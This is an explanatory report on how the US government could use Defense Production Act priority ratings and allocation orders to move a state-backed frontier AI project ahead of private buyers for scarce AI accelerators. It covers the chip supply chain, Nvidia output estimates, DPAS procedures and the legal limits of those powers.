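# Giving a state-backed AI project priority for scarce chips

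## Why AI chips are scarce and what chip priority means

Chip priority means that a government moves an order for AI chips ahead of orders that other buyers have already placed. These chips, called accelerators, do the arithmetic of AI systems far faster than ordinary computer chips. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Private frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use hundreds of thousands of accelerators. As of late 2026, factories cannot make as many as customers want, and customers have booked much of the output years ahead. Without priority, a government that started its own frontier AI project would have to wait behind those customers.

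A state-backed AI project could move up the queue for chips in several ways. The United States can invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president put national defense orders first. Governments can also bargain with allies that host chip factories, withhold export licenses to keep chips at home, or sign advance purchase agreements, as large companies do.

A state-backed project is an effort to develop frontier AI that one or more governments own, fund or direct. The definition covers both a national laboratory with government staff and a private company that builds models under government contract and direction. A frontier lab can therefore be such a project's rival or its contractor, and much of the argument about chip priority depends on which it is.

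### From design to server rack

Nvidia designs its newest accelerator platform, Vera Rubin, in California but owns no chip factory. It sends its finished designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. AMD, its closest American competitor in GPUs, and Google, which designs TPUs largely for its own data centers, do the same.

TSMC is the foundry for nearly all advanced AI chips, and it does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that almost all AI companies work with it, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's results. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon wafers, discs that each yield a few dozen large processors. Each wafer takes months to go through hundreds of steps. Vera Rubin uses the processes TSMC calls 5nm and 3nm, and a smaller number means a newer, denser process. A single Dutch company,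 ASML, supplies the most demanding machines in these factories.

Most advanced AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly enough to avoid leaving the processor idle. Only three companies make HBM in large quantities: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American company Micron, which does much of its production in Asia.

Advanced packaging then joins the processors and memory stacks into one unit, over a layer of wiring much finer than any circuit board could carry. Vera Rubin uses CoWoS, TSMC's main version of this packaging. The unit sits on a substrate, a small multilayered board that connects it to the rest of the server. Nvidia named the companies at this end of the chain in a November 2026 announcement. Amkor, an American company, and SPIL, a Taiwanese one, add packaging capacity. Kinsus in Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics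 in South Korea supply substrates. Foxconn, also Taiwanese, builds GPU and networking systems in plants around the world.

So American companies control the designs, but most of the physical work happens in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC's factories in Arizona only partly change this. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), AsiaAI.FYI's summary of Taiwanese reporting, treats it as an open question how much of the Arizona output will be packaged in the United States and how much will have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging.

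### How much the factories make, and who gets it

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Nvidia doesn't report how many chips it sells, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Nvidia put its revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity at about $25 billion for the older Blackwell generation and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. It expected Vera Rubin to bring in a fifth of data center revenue in the October quarter. On those figures, Nvidia sold about 4 gigawatts of equipment that quarter, or 16 gigawatts a year at the same pace. Nvidia also said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.5 million GPUs. At that ratio, 16 gigawatts is between five and six million accelerators a year. The estimate could easily be off by a million or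 more, since the generations draw different amounts of power and some of the revenue comes from other products.

Demand for AI chips exceeds supply. In August, Nvidia said its customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling in its fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028, but that it could supply growth of only about 70 percent. For every $100 of equipment sold the year before, customers would want about $200 worth and get about $170, leaving 15 percent of demand unmet. Nvidia has since found a little more supply, and in November it raised its growth forecast to 75 percent (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026). On 1 December, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*, 2026). The company expects the shortage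 to last at least until the end of fiscal year 2028.

The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the handful of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run the biggest clouds. They accounted for $60.1 billion of the October quarter's data center revenue, or 56 percent, by the figures in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Nvidia publishes no such split by named customer, though it has announced some very large orders:

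- Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is adding 2 million GPUs over two years from August 2026. That is about a sixth of the output estimated above, and a smaller share as output grows.
- OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, with deployments running through 2030. At the October pace Nvidia would need nine months to make that much if it served nobody else.

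The labs' own share is harder to measure. Kress estimated that the major frontier labs would account for about 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). Labs also rent a great deal of computing power from the hyperscalers, so their share of Nvidia's output is larger if the estimate counts only chips they buy or finance themselves. The estimate also excludes chips from other designers, especially Google's TPUs.

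Further up the supply chain, the buyers are different. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports, citing supply chain sources, that Nvidia and Apple dominate both TSMC's advanced processes and its packaging, and that AWS has recently gained 3nm capacity for its own chips. Smartphones still brought in 21 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, compared with 68 percent for the category that includes AI chips. A government that claimed 3nm wafers might therefore take some from a phone maker without taking any from an AI lab.

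Nvidia, for its part, holds a place in its own suppliers' queues. Its supply commitments, the sums it has promised for components and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. Some of the agreements run to the end of the decade, as Kress said on the November call that Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, analysed. (Huang, the founder and chief executive, resigned that month, and the board reinstated him ten days later.)

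### Which step holds output back

For several years, the usual explanation for the scarcity of AI chips was a shortage of packaging capacity, and that shortage continues. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July 2026. By September, Chen was also describing shortages of 3nm and 2nm wafers. Memory has become a third constraint, most clearly visible in prices. On a call in August, Nvidia cited "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and warned that rising component costs would cut its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent by the end of the fiscal year. When an analyst on the call asked Huang which constraint made the difference between 70 percent growth and 100 percent, he did not single one out.

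Wafers, packaging and memory all seem to limit output at present, so expanding one would soon leave output limited by another. Of the two steps that TSMC controls, wafer production looks harder to expand, because building a chip factory takes longer than equipping a packaging line. A government that put its order first at Nvidia but did nothing about memory or packaging would therefore only be first in line for chips that Nvidia could already finish.

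### Why output cannot jump

Suppliers have the money to expand, but each addition to capacity has its own waiting time. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and Nvidia estimates that the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending will be nearly $800 billion this year and $1.3 trillion next year.

Packaging capacity is growing fastest. TSMC should be able to process about 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 and plans for 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027 and a wait of at least seven to nine months for the machines for a new line. If those numbers hold, packaging capacity will grow by a little over half in a year when Nvidia's customers alone want to double their purchases. TSMC may also raise its packaging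 prices by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Higher prices would help determine who gets the capacity but would not speed up delivery of the machines.

Substrate capacity takes longer to expand. Kinsus has agreed to increase the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to finish the expansion in the third quarter of 2028.

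Wafer production takes the longest to expand. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona factory and is installing the equipment, but it does not expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3nm factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, which should start production in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's investor call. TSMC also told investors that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year, that chipmaking equipment was hard to get, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, a Korean report.

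So the total supply of accelerators is close to fixed for a year or more. If a government claimed 500,000 for delivery in 2027, other customers would receive about 500,000 fewer that year, because the factories would not make extra to replace them. Nvidia's equipment would be easy to transfer, because any customer can run any model on the same racks. TPUs would be harder to divert, since Google designs them around its own data centers and software.

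AI chips need a building and a power supply, and Huang said in August that customers often have to secure land, power and the building shell two or three years ahead. If private companies were about to receive more chips than they could plug in, a government could take some with little harm to anyone. But TSMC told investors in October that demand still exceeded supply, and that it had checked its customers' data center construction, finances and power supply, including by sending a team to the United States. TSMC has an interest in saying so, but it also stands to lose billions if it builds factories for chips that nobody can switch on. A state-backed project would need a powered site too, or the chips it received through priority would sit idle.

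### New chips and installed chips

Chip priority applies only to chips that the supplier has not yet delivered. A lab that loses its place in the queue waits longer for its next shipment, but it keeps every accelerator it already owns or rents and continues to serve its customers. By contrast, a government that seized a running data center would take away computing power immediately. It would also need different legal powers and, in most democracies, would owe the owner compensation.

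The two are closer than they sound because the industry is growing so fast. When sales double every year, as Nvidia's roughly did over the past twelve months, one year's deliveries are worth about as much as those of all earlier years together. A lab that received nothing for a year would still have its old machines, but rivals who started level with it would have twice as many. A priority that took a large enough share for long enough could lead to displacement, which means that the state pushes private labs out of frontier development instead of overtaking them in open competition.

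### The 2024 Commission proposal

The idea of giving an American AI project this kind of priority entered public debate through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its annual report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations. In the first, MeriTalk reported, the Commission asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission used AGI to mean systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the program's model was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb.

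In the one clause that affects chips, the Commission recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. DX is the higher of two ratings under the Commerce Department regulation that carries out the DPA's priority powers, and a supplier must fill DX orders before all lower-rated and unrated ones. The recommendation did not define the ecosystem. Accelerators and memory would surely count, and transformers and cooling equipment for data centers might.

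The same recommendation asked for long-term contracts and funding for leading AI companies, as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* notes. (The headline overstates the matter, since the Commission only advises Congress.) The plan therefore differs from a government laboratory that competes with private labs, because the rated orders could come from OpenAI or Microsoft as contractors. The companies that lost their places in the queue would then be those without a contract, which might include other frontier labs, phone makers, hospitals and foreign cloud providers.

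The Obsolete Newsletter, run by a freelance journalist, accused the Commission of calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". This criticism matters for chip priority because the case for taking chips from customers who have already ordered them depends on national urgency, which in turn depends on the claim that China is racing too.

In February 2025 two of the commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal with Axios (2025), which found that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China but had little appetite for regulating the AI industry. As far as is publicly known, Congress has neither created the program nor ordered a DX rating for AI chips. Governments that want accelerators have mostly bought them through commercial channels. Nvidia's sales for what it calls sovereign AI, largely through regional cloud companies, more than tripled in the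 year to July 2026. That month the company announced a joint project with Noetra, which it describes as Japan's national AI company.

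## How a Defense Production Act rating moves an order ahead of others

The DX rating that the Commission wanted for AI is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), which American agencies use every day. DPAS is the Commerce Department regulation that applies Title I of the DPA, the part on priorities, to industrial goods. When an agency attaches a rating to an order, a supplier that cannot deliver everything on time must fill that order before any unrated one.

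Most ratings are not for emergencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 2.5 million ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024 in its June 2025 report, *Defense Production Act*. The Defense Department placed about 2.1 million, which its officials estimated from the number of contracts they had awarded. The Energy Department placed 412,204, all but four of them through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Homeland Security placed 1,536, Health and Human Services 82, and Commerce itself 13.

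The Defense Production Act is temporary. Most of it lapsed on 30 September 2025 while Congress argued over reforms, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress has since revived it for months at a time, and the latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), expires on 11 December 2026. A pending bill would renew the act for five years but set new conditions for using Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. A project that hoped to use ratings in 2027 would therefore need Congress to renew the law first.

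### Getting a rating onto an order

An agency can rate an order only to support an approved program. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce office that runs the DPAS, set out the current procedure when it revised the regulation. The secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must first sign a written finding that the program is "necessary or appropriate" for national defense, which here covers military and energy production, space, stockpiling, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

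Next, an official with delegated authority has to place the order. Commerce has given five agencies standing permission to rate orders for industrial goods: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the rest of the government. Anyone else, including a company, has to ask Commerce for permission on Form BIS-999.

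The order itself needs four things:

- a rating, made up of the symbol DO or DX and a code for the program, such as DO-A7 for military electronics;
- a required delivery date;
- the signature of an authorized official;
- a statement that certifies the order for national defense use and tells the supplier to follow the regulation.

An agency can also add a rating to an order already in the queue, and the supplier must give that order preference from the day it receives the change. Health and Human Services did this with an order for respirator masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. If a private frontier lab became a government contractor, an agency might likewise rate the lab's existing orders for accelerators.

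Commerce can let a company place rated orders before the government has signed the main contract. The company needs a sponsoring agency and pays the cancellation costs if the government never signs. In deciding whether to allow this, Commerce considers whether the product has a long lead time, as accelerators do, and how the orders would affect suppliers and other approved programs.

A rating gives the government an earlier place in the queue at the same price. The Bureau notes that suppliers need not cut their prices or offer rated customers better terms than they offer on comparable unrated orders.

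### What the supplier has to do

A supplier must accept or reject a DO order in writing within 15 working days and a DX order within 10, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). If it rejects the order, it must give its reasons, and only a few are allowed. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a guide from the American chip foundry SkyWater Technology, lists the main ones. The supplier may refuse if the buyer will not meet its terms of sale or payment, or if the supplier doesn't normally sell the item. It may also refuse if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for that item in two years.

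Under the own-use exception, a company that kept every chip for its own data centers could reject a rated order. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of its production that it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater, according to the copy of the regulation published by FEMA, the federal emergency agency. Selling more TPUs to other companies would therefore increase the number that a government could claim from Google.

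Nvidia could not refuse a rated order on the grounds that hyperscalers had already booked the year's output, because the regulation requires it to move their unrated orders aside. If it still could not meet the requested date, it would have to refuse that date and offer the earliest one it could meet.

Once a supplier has accepted a rated order, it reschedules other work only as far as it needs to. The Bureau gives the example of a company with a DO order due on 3 June that receives a DX order due on 15 July. If the company can meet both dates, it changes nothing. If it can't, it must divert partly made goods, and even finished goods waiting to ship to an unrated customer. A lab could therefore lose racks set aside for it in a warehouse, though not racks it had already received. If the supplier later finds that the rated order will be late, it must tell the customer at once, explain why and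 give a new date.

If a supplier breaks an unrated contract to fill a rated one, the DPA bars the other customer from recovering damages for the delay. Congress set the fine for disobeying a rated order at $10,000 in 1950 and has never raised it. FEMA proposed $100,000 in November 2024, but even that would be trivial for a company of Nvidia's size. Willful violation is also a crime that can bring a prison sentence, which executives probably take more seriously.

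### How DO and DX orders rank

DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both, as the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* states for government buyers. Orders with the same symbol rank equally regardless of the program code that follows it, so a DO order for ammunition does not outrank a DO order for servers.

When two accepted orders of the same rank conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier delivery date. If both are due on the same day, it first fills the one it received earlier. An agency that orders late can therefore get ahead of an earlier order of the same rank by asking for an earlier delivery date, but only if the supplier can meet that date without disrupting rated work it has already accepted. A supplier that cannot resolve a conflict asks for "special priorities assistance", first from the agency that placed the order and then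 from Commerce. Officials may get all the parties to sign a letter of understanding, or Commerce may issue a directive.

DX is meant for the few programs of the highest national priority. In the Defense Department, only the secretary or the deputy secretary can approve a DX rating. The Defense Department also determines which programs of the NNSA, part of the Energy Department, are eligible for DX. The NNSA keeps a list of these programs under the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order of 5 August. The Defense Department's role explains why the 2024 Commission addressed its recommendation to the secretary of defense.

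For an AI project, a DO rating might well be enough, because it takes priority over the unrated orders that hyperscalers, labs and phone makers place. A DX rating would matter where other defense work needs the same parts. Rated buyers competed with each other during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to GAO, more than ten companies with priority ratings were trying to buy meltblown fabric, a material for respirators, at the same time. Their ratings did little to settle who should get it, and the agencies had to start meeting to discuss the effects on suppliers.

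### A worked example: 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a production line makes 500,000 accelerators in six months, and four groups of customers have ordered all of them. The government then places a DO-rated order for 100,000, due within the same six months. The line cannot speed up, so 400,000 remain for everyone else.

The regulation puts rated orders ahead of unrated ones but lets the supplier decide, subject to its contracts, which unrated customers wait. The table compares an equal cut for all unrated customers with one that protects the supplier's largest unrated customer. The customers and numbers are hypothetical.

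| Customer | Deliveries without the rated order | Equal cut for all | Largest customer protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed project | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hyperscaler | 200,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| Private frontier lab | 150,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Smaller clouds | 90,000 | 72,000 | 60,000 |
| Other companies | 60,000 | 48,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

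The government's order is the same in both cases, but the lab loses a fifth of its deliveries in one and a third in the other. The government might never learn which happened. FEMA officials told GAO that agencies can generally track the ratings they place but cannot see whether a company had to delay unrated orders to comply.

The delivery date also affects who waits. The line makes about 83,000 accelerators a month, so the government's order takes up roughly five weeks of production. If the whole order is due at the end of the sixth month, the supplier can fill it from the last five weeks' output without delaying customers with earlier dates. If it is due at the end of the second month, it takes 60 percent of everything the line has made by then. If the supplier kept its other customers in their original sequence, those next in line would wait about five weeks longer. Accelerators delayed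 past the sixth month would take up part of the seventh month's output, so the delay would continue until the line grew or a customer cancelled.

The result changes if the private lab is the government's contractor. Suppose an agency rates 100,000 of the 150,000 accelerators the lab has already ordered. The lab gets those sooner and some other deliveries come later, but nobody's six-month total has to fall, because the rating doesn't add to demand.

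An order of 100,000 accelerators would be small for Nvidia as a whole, at 3 or 4 percent of six months' output at the October 2026 pace estimated earlier. The accelerators and their surrounding equipment would cost around $11 billion at Vera Rubin prices, based on Nvidia's own ratios of GPUs and revenue to data center power.

### What happens at the memory and packaging steps

The regulation requires a supplier with a rated order to place rated orders for whatever it needs to fill it, and those suppliers must do the same with theirs. Otherwise, a rated order placed with Nvidia would only change which customers Nvidia served first. In the Bureau's example, a company with a DO-A3 order for a ship's navigation system must use the DO-A3 rating when it buys the semiconductors. Every order along the chain must include all four elements of a rated order. Companies may leave the rating off orders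 below $125,000, or half the government's threshold for simplified purchasing if that is greater, provided they can get the goods on time without it.

For the 100,000 accelerators, Nvidia would have to order wafers, memory, packaging and substrates under the government's rating. If each accelerator takes eight stacks of HBM, Nvidia would need 800,000 rated stacks to reach the packaging plant well before the government's delivery date. It could put rated and unrated quantities on the same purchase order as long as it marked which was which. It could also use memory from its own stock and replace it with a rated order placed within 90 days.

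Which customers lose supply depends on whether Nvidia passes the rating down to its suppliers. If Nvidia fills the government's order from wafers it has already booked, its other customers get fewer chips, as in the table. But if it places a rated order for extra wafers on top of its booking, the foundry would have to take the capacity from other unrated work, such as Apple's phone processors or AMD's GPUs. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to prefer the second option, since it would keep its other customers supplied. It would also need extra memory and packaging to finish the additional processors.

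American law cannot compel much of this chain. The Bureau acknowledges that ratings have no legal authority outside the United States, so priority from TSMC's plants in Taiwan and the Korean memory makers would depend on arrangements between governments. Inside the country, a rating could bind Nvidia, Micron's American factories, TSMC's in Arizona, and Amkor for any packaging it does there.

A supplier may not use an ordinary rating to buy production equipment or build a new plant unless Commerce or another authorized agency has given separate permission. For example, a packaging firm with a rated order could move Nvidia's government work to the front of its existing line, but it would need that permission to get priority for new packaging machines.

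A rating can also fail to reach a supplier because someone misunderstands the rules. Defense and health officials told GAO that their program offices and industry partners do not always understand how a rating applies through the supply chain. Members of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, had seen ratings stop before they reached lower-tier suppliers, partly because vendors did not know they had to pass them on. *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025), GAO's testimony to Congress on the same findings, described training that both departments had begun in response. GAO did not measure how often ratings fail to reach suppliers. Nvidia and Micron have lawyers who can read the regulation, so mistakes seem more likely among the smaller firms that supply substrates, chemicals and connectors, but one missing part would still be enough to delay a rack.

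### Which agency could rate chips for an AI project

The regulation's list of approved programs includes aircraft, ships, ammunition, border security and several kinds of energy work, but has no entry for AI. But the existing categories are broad, and the Defense Department uses them freely. It rates all its procurement contracts on the ground that each supports an approved program, according to GAO's description of the department's documentation. If the department bought accelerators for a military AI system, it could probably place them under "electronic and communications equipment" or its miscellaneous category and routinely give them a DO rating.

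The Department of Homeland Security has the next best claim to approve the project. Its secretary can approve any national defense program outside the military and energy categories, and its current list of approved programs includes intelligence systems and critical infrastructure protection. The Commerce Department runs the priority rating system but cannot approve a program by itself.

A private lab with a contract to deliver a trained general-purpose model to the government would apparently need separate permission from Commerce to buy accelerators with a rating. Under the regulation, companies normally cannot use a rating to buy "computers when not used as production items", and the lab would be buying the accelerators as tools for the job. Commerce can grant permission if the lack of computers would delay a rated order. The restriction would not affect an agency that bought accelerators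 for itself or a manufacturer that built a supercomputer for the government to own.

#### The Energy Department

The Energy Department seems well suited to host a state-backed project because its national laboratories already run some of the world's largest supercomputers. In 2026 it also gained new authority under the part of the DPA that lets the government prioritize orders that would maximize domestic energy supplies. The president had delegated that power to the Commerce secretary, with Energy making one of the required findings. An executive order of 13 March 2026 allowed the two secretaries to use it independently. In September the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) extended the power to the interior secretary and gave Interior the same authority as Energy to approve and rate energy programs within its field.

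All of these powers concern energy. The Energy Department's August order defines the programs it may approve as "energy production and construction, distribution and use, and directly related activities". An AI system that controlled a power grid or designed reactors might qualify as directly related, but a general-purpose frontier model is much harder to fit under this definition. The department could argue that a data center counts because it uses energy, though the same argument would cover a shopping mall.

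The wider powers would help more with a project's electricity. The department could plausibly rate orders of transformers, turbines and cables for a new power plant at the project's site.

The NNSA is in a stronger position because its weapons programs are already approved and its laboratories simulate nuclear explosions on large computers, so it could rate accelerators for that work today. A rule in the August order might also let an AI project benefit from a weapons program's rating. When several programs pay for a single item that cannot be usefully divided, officials must give the whole item the highest rating that applies to any of them. If a DX weapons program and an AI project shared the cost of a supercomputer, the entire machine might therefore qualify for DX. The department wrote the rule for its weapons contractors, and it is uncertain whether the rule could be used this way. The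 department's lawyers would have to agree, and other agencies with DX programs would have good reason to object.

The Energy Department would need a new written determination for its own AI project, either from its under secretary or from the head of the office that handles energy emergencies. It could instead ask the Defense Department to approve the project as a military program. That seems safer, because the definition of military programs doesn't require anyone to show how the project relates to energy supplies.

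### Dodge's case for rating GPUs

The most direct legal argument for using Title I on AI chips came from outside the defense field. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a white paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposed that the government build its own cloud computing service. Joel Dodge was concerned about the market power of the few companies that control the computing AI depends on. A public cloud would give an alternative to government users, and later to researchers and other citizens. Congress could pay for one, but Dodge argued that the president could start without Congress if it didn't.

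Dodge concluded that GPUs for a public cloud fall within the act's definition of national defense. GPUs have military uses, and the federal government spent $4.6 billion on AI in 2023, nearly all of it through the Defense Department. Congress also widened the definition in 2003 to cover critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems, and a 2013 presidential directive lists information technology as a critical sector. Dodge argued that because GPUs were scarce, the president could invoke Title I to put the government's order ahead of private ones, much as the Biden administration used the act during the 2022 baby formula shortage. Dodge named Commerce, Defense, Energy and the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security as possible hosts for the cloud.

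The first half of this argument is convincing. If baby formula can fall under the DPA, it is hard to see why accelerators could not. The argument about the cloud's purpose is weaker. The law refers to *protecting and restoring* critical infrastructure, while Dodge wanted to build a new service, partly to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Dodge answered that private clouds are vulnerable to cyberattack, so a public one would make the whole system more secure. A court might accept that, but a project to build military AI would not need this extra argument.

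Dodge also wrote that the president must make two formal findings about scarcity before invoking Title I. This requirement can hardly apply to every rated order, because agencies place about 360,000 ratings a year without a new presidential finding for each.

Dodge expected the money available under the act to buy only thousands of Nvidia's H100s, then the leading accelerator, at up to $30,000 each. Even so, the paper acknowledged that the purchase could displace important private uses in the near term, and cited an earlier GAO report in which experts worried about makers of lifesaving medical equipment. Dodge thought the pressure might ease in the long run as new factories opened, but two years later the shortage continues.

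## Legal limits on directing chips away from private buyers

The government's power to move its orders ahead of private ones comes from a single section of the Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4511, which gives the president two powers. The priority power, which is the basis for every DO and DX rating, lets the president require a company to accept defense contracts it can perform and to complete them before other work. The allocation power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in any manner and to any extent that seems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

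Congress excluded employment contracts from the priority power, so a state-backed project could use it to get chips ahead of a private lab but not to take the lab's researchers. The statute's language is otherwise very broad, and the meaning of national defense has grown since 1950. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention.

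### When the president must make findings

The main limit on both powers is in subsection (b). The president may not use them "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without first finding that:

- the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense;
- defense needs cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the material's normal civilian distribution so badly that it causes "appreciable hardship".

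To make the second finding, the president has to conclude that without these powers the government could get what it needs only by disrupting the market, for example by outbidding all other buyers for chips.

Readers of the act disagree about when the findings apply. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service treated them as a condition for any use of Title I, and Dodge read the act the same way in the 2024 proposal for a public cloud. If this reading is correct, an agency could not give even a small order of accelerators a priority rating until the president had made findings about the whole market.

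The text better supports a narrower reading. The Research Service's summary leaves out the words about general distribution, and an order for 100,000 accelerators, 3 or 4 percent of six months' output by the earlier estimate, would hardly control general distribution. The energy subsection of the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lists requiring "priority performance" and controlling "the distribution of any supplies" separately, so Congress seems to have considered them different acts. Practice also fits the narrower reading. Agencies have placed millions of ratings without a presidential finding for each one, and Executive Order 13603, which has governed how agencies use the act since 2012, calls for the findings only when a department wants to control general distribution.

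But the broader reading has some support. Subsection (b) restricts all the powers in the section, including the priority power, and the government could control a market by issuing enough ratings. If rated orders took two million accelerators a year, a third or more of Nvidia's estimated output, private buyers could fairly argue that the government was in effect controlling distribution. The act doesn't specify what share of supply amounts to control.

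If the president did have to make the findings, they would be easier to make for a large project than for a small one, so the requirement would protect private labs least against the largest claims. Nobody would dispute that accelerators are scarce. Hardship across the civilian market would be hard to argue if the project needed 100,000 accelerators, because it could probably get them by paying a premium. A project that needed two million could not buy them without driving up the price for everyone.

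### How allocation orders go beyond ratings

A rating takes effect only through a purchase, so the government can claim no more chips than it pays for. Allocation orders do not have this limit. The Commerce Department's regulation provides for three kinds:

- A set-aside requires a supplier to reserve materials or capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet.
- A directive requires a company to do something or to stop doing it, such as diverting a factory from one product to another.
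- An allotment fixes the largest amount of a material, service or facility that may go to a particular use.

The hypothetical production line from the previous section makes 500,000 accelerators in six months. A set-aside could reserve 200,000 of them for a project that had not yet signed a contract. A directive could make the line's owner stop producing gaming chips and use the capacity for accelerators. An allotment could limit commercial AI training to 150,000 accelerators, even if the government bought none of the others. A private lab might then be unable to buy finished chips that were in stock, even if it had the money and the supplier was willing to sell.

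Under the regulation, Commerce may use allocation only when ratings would not meet defense needs or would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to normal supply. It must first write a plan that covers the quantities, the duration and the expected effect on the civilian market, and it may not make one company give up a disproportionate share of that market. Officials would at least learn from the plan how many chips private buyers stood to lose, which agencies generally cannot see when they use ratings. Under any interpretation, a limit on commercial training would also control general distribution, so the president would have to approve both findings.

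The government has barely used its allocation power outside the Korean War and the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the former military appeals judge James Baker, cited in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). It rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian production during the war, and redirected medical supplies during the pandemic. If a chip company challenged an allotment in court, both sides would have few precedents to rely on.

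### Computing power that is already installed

The act covers services as well as materials, and agencies regularly use ratings to buy software and IT services. Rozenshtein gives the example of the government getting priority access to Anthropic's API, through which customers' programs use its models. By the same logic, an agency could place a rated order with AWS or Microsoft, which sell time on accelerators that are already running. Nothing in the act appears to exempt machines that another customer is using.

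Suppose a lab has reserved 200,000 accelerators from a cloud company for three years, and an agency places a rated order for the use of 50,000. If the company has only 20,000 free, it must take the other 30,000 from unrated customers, and it could take them all from the lab. The lab would then lose working accelerators, perhaps within weeks. The project would gain accelerators that were already installed and powered, which might be more useful to a government in a hurry than a place in Nvidia's queue.

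No court has tested this on a large scale, and the companies would have some defenses. A supplier may normally reject a rated order for a service it does not perform. A project that wanted a whole data center to itself, with its own guards and security-cleared staff, might be asking for something the cloud company doesn't sell. A lab that sells access to its models but does not rent out accelerators could probably refuse an order for raw computing power for the same reason. It would still have to fill a rated order for its models before other customers' orders, which would use some of its chips.

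Taking over a lab's own data center would be even harder. The original 1950 act let the president requisition property and pay for it, but Congress let that part of the law lapse in 1953. Government lawyers might argue that the power to allocate "facilities" achieves much the same thing, but a court would probably ask why Congress wrote a separate requisition power if allocation already covered it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court also stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, because no statute authorized it.

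### What a lab could claim for lost chips

A lab that lost chips to a rated order would probably recover nothing from the supplier that had promised them. The act frees a company from damages and penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Suppliers such as Nvidia are therefore unlikely to challenge an order on a customer's behalf, since they would risk little by obeying a doubtful order and would commit a crime by willfully refusing a valid one.

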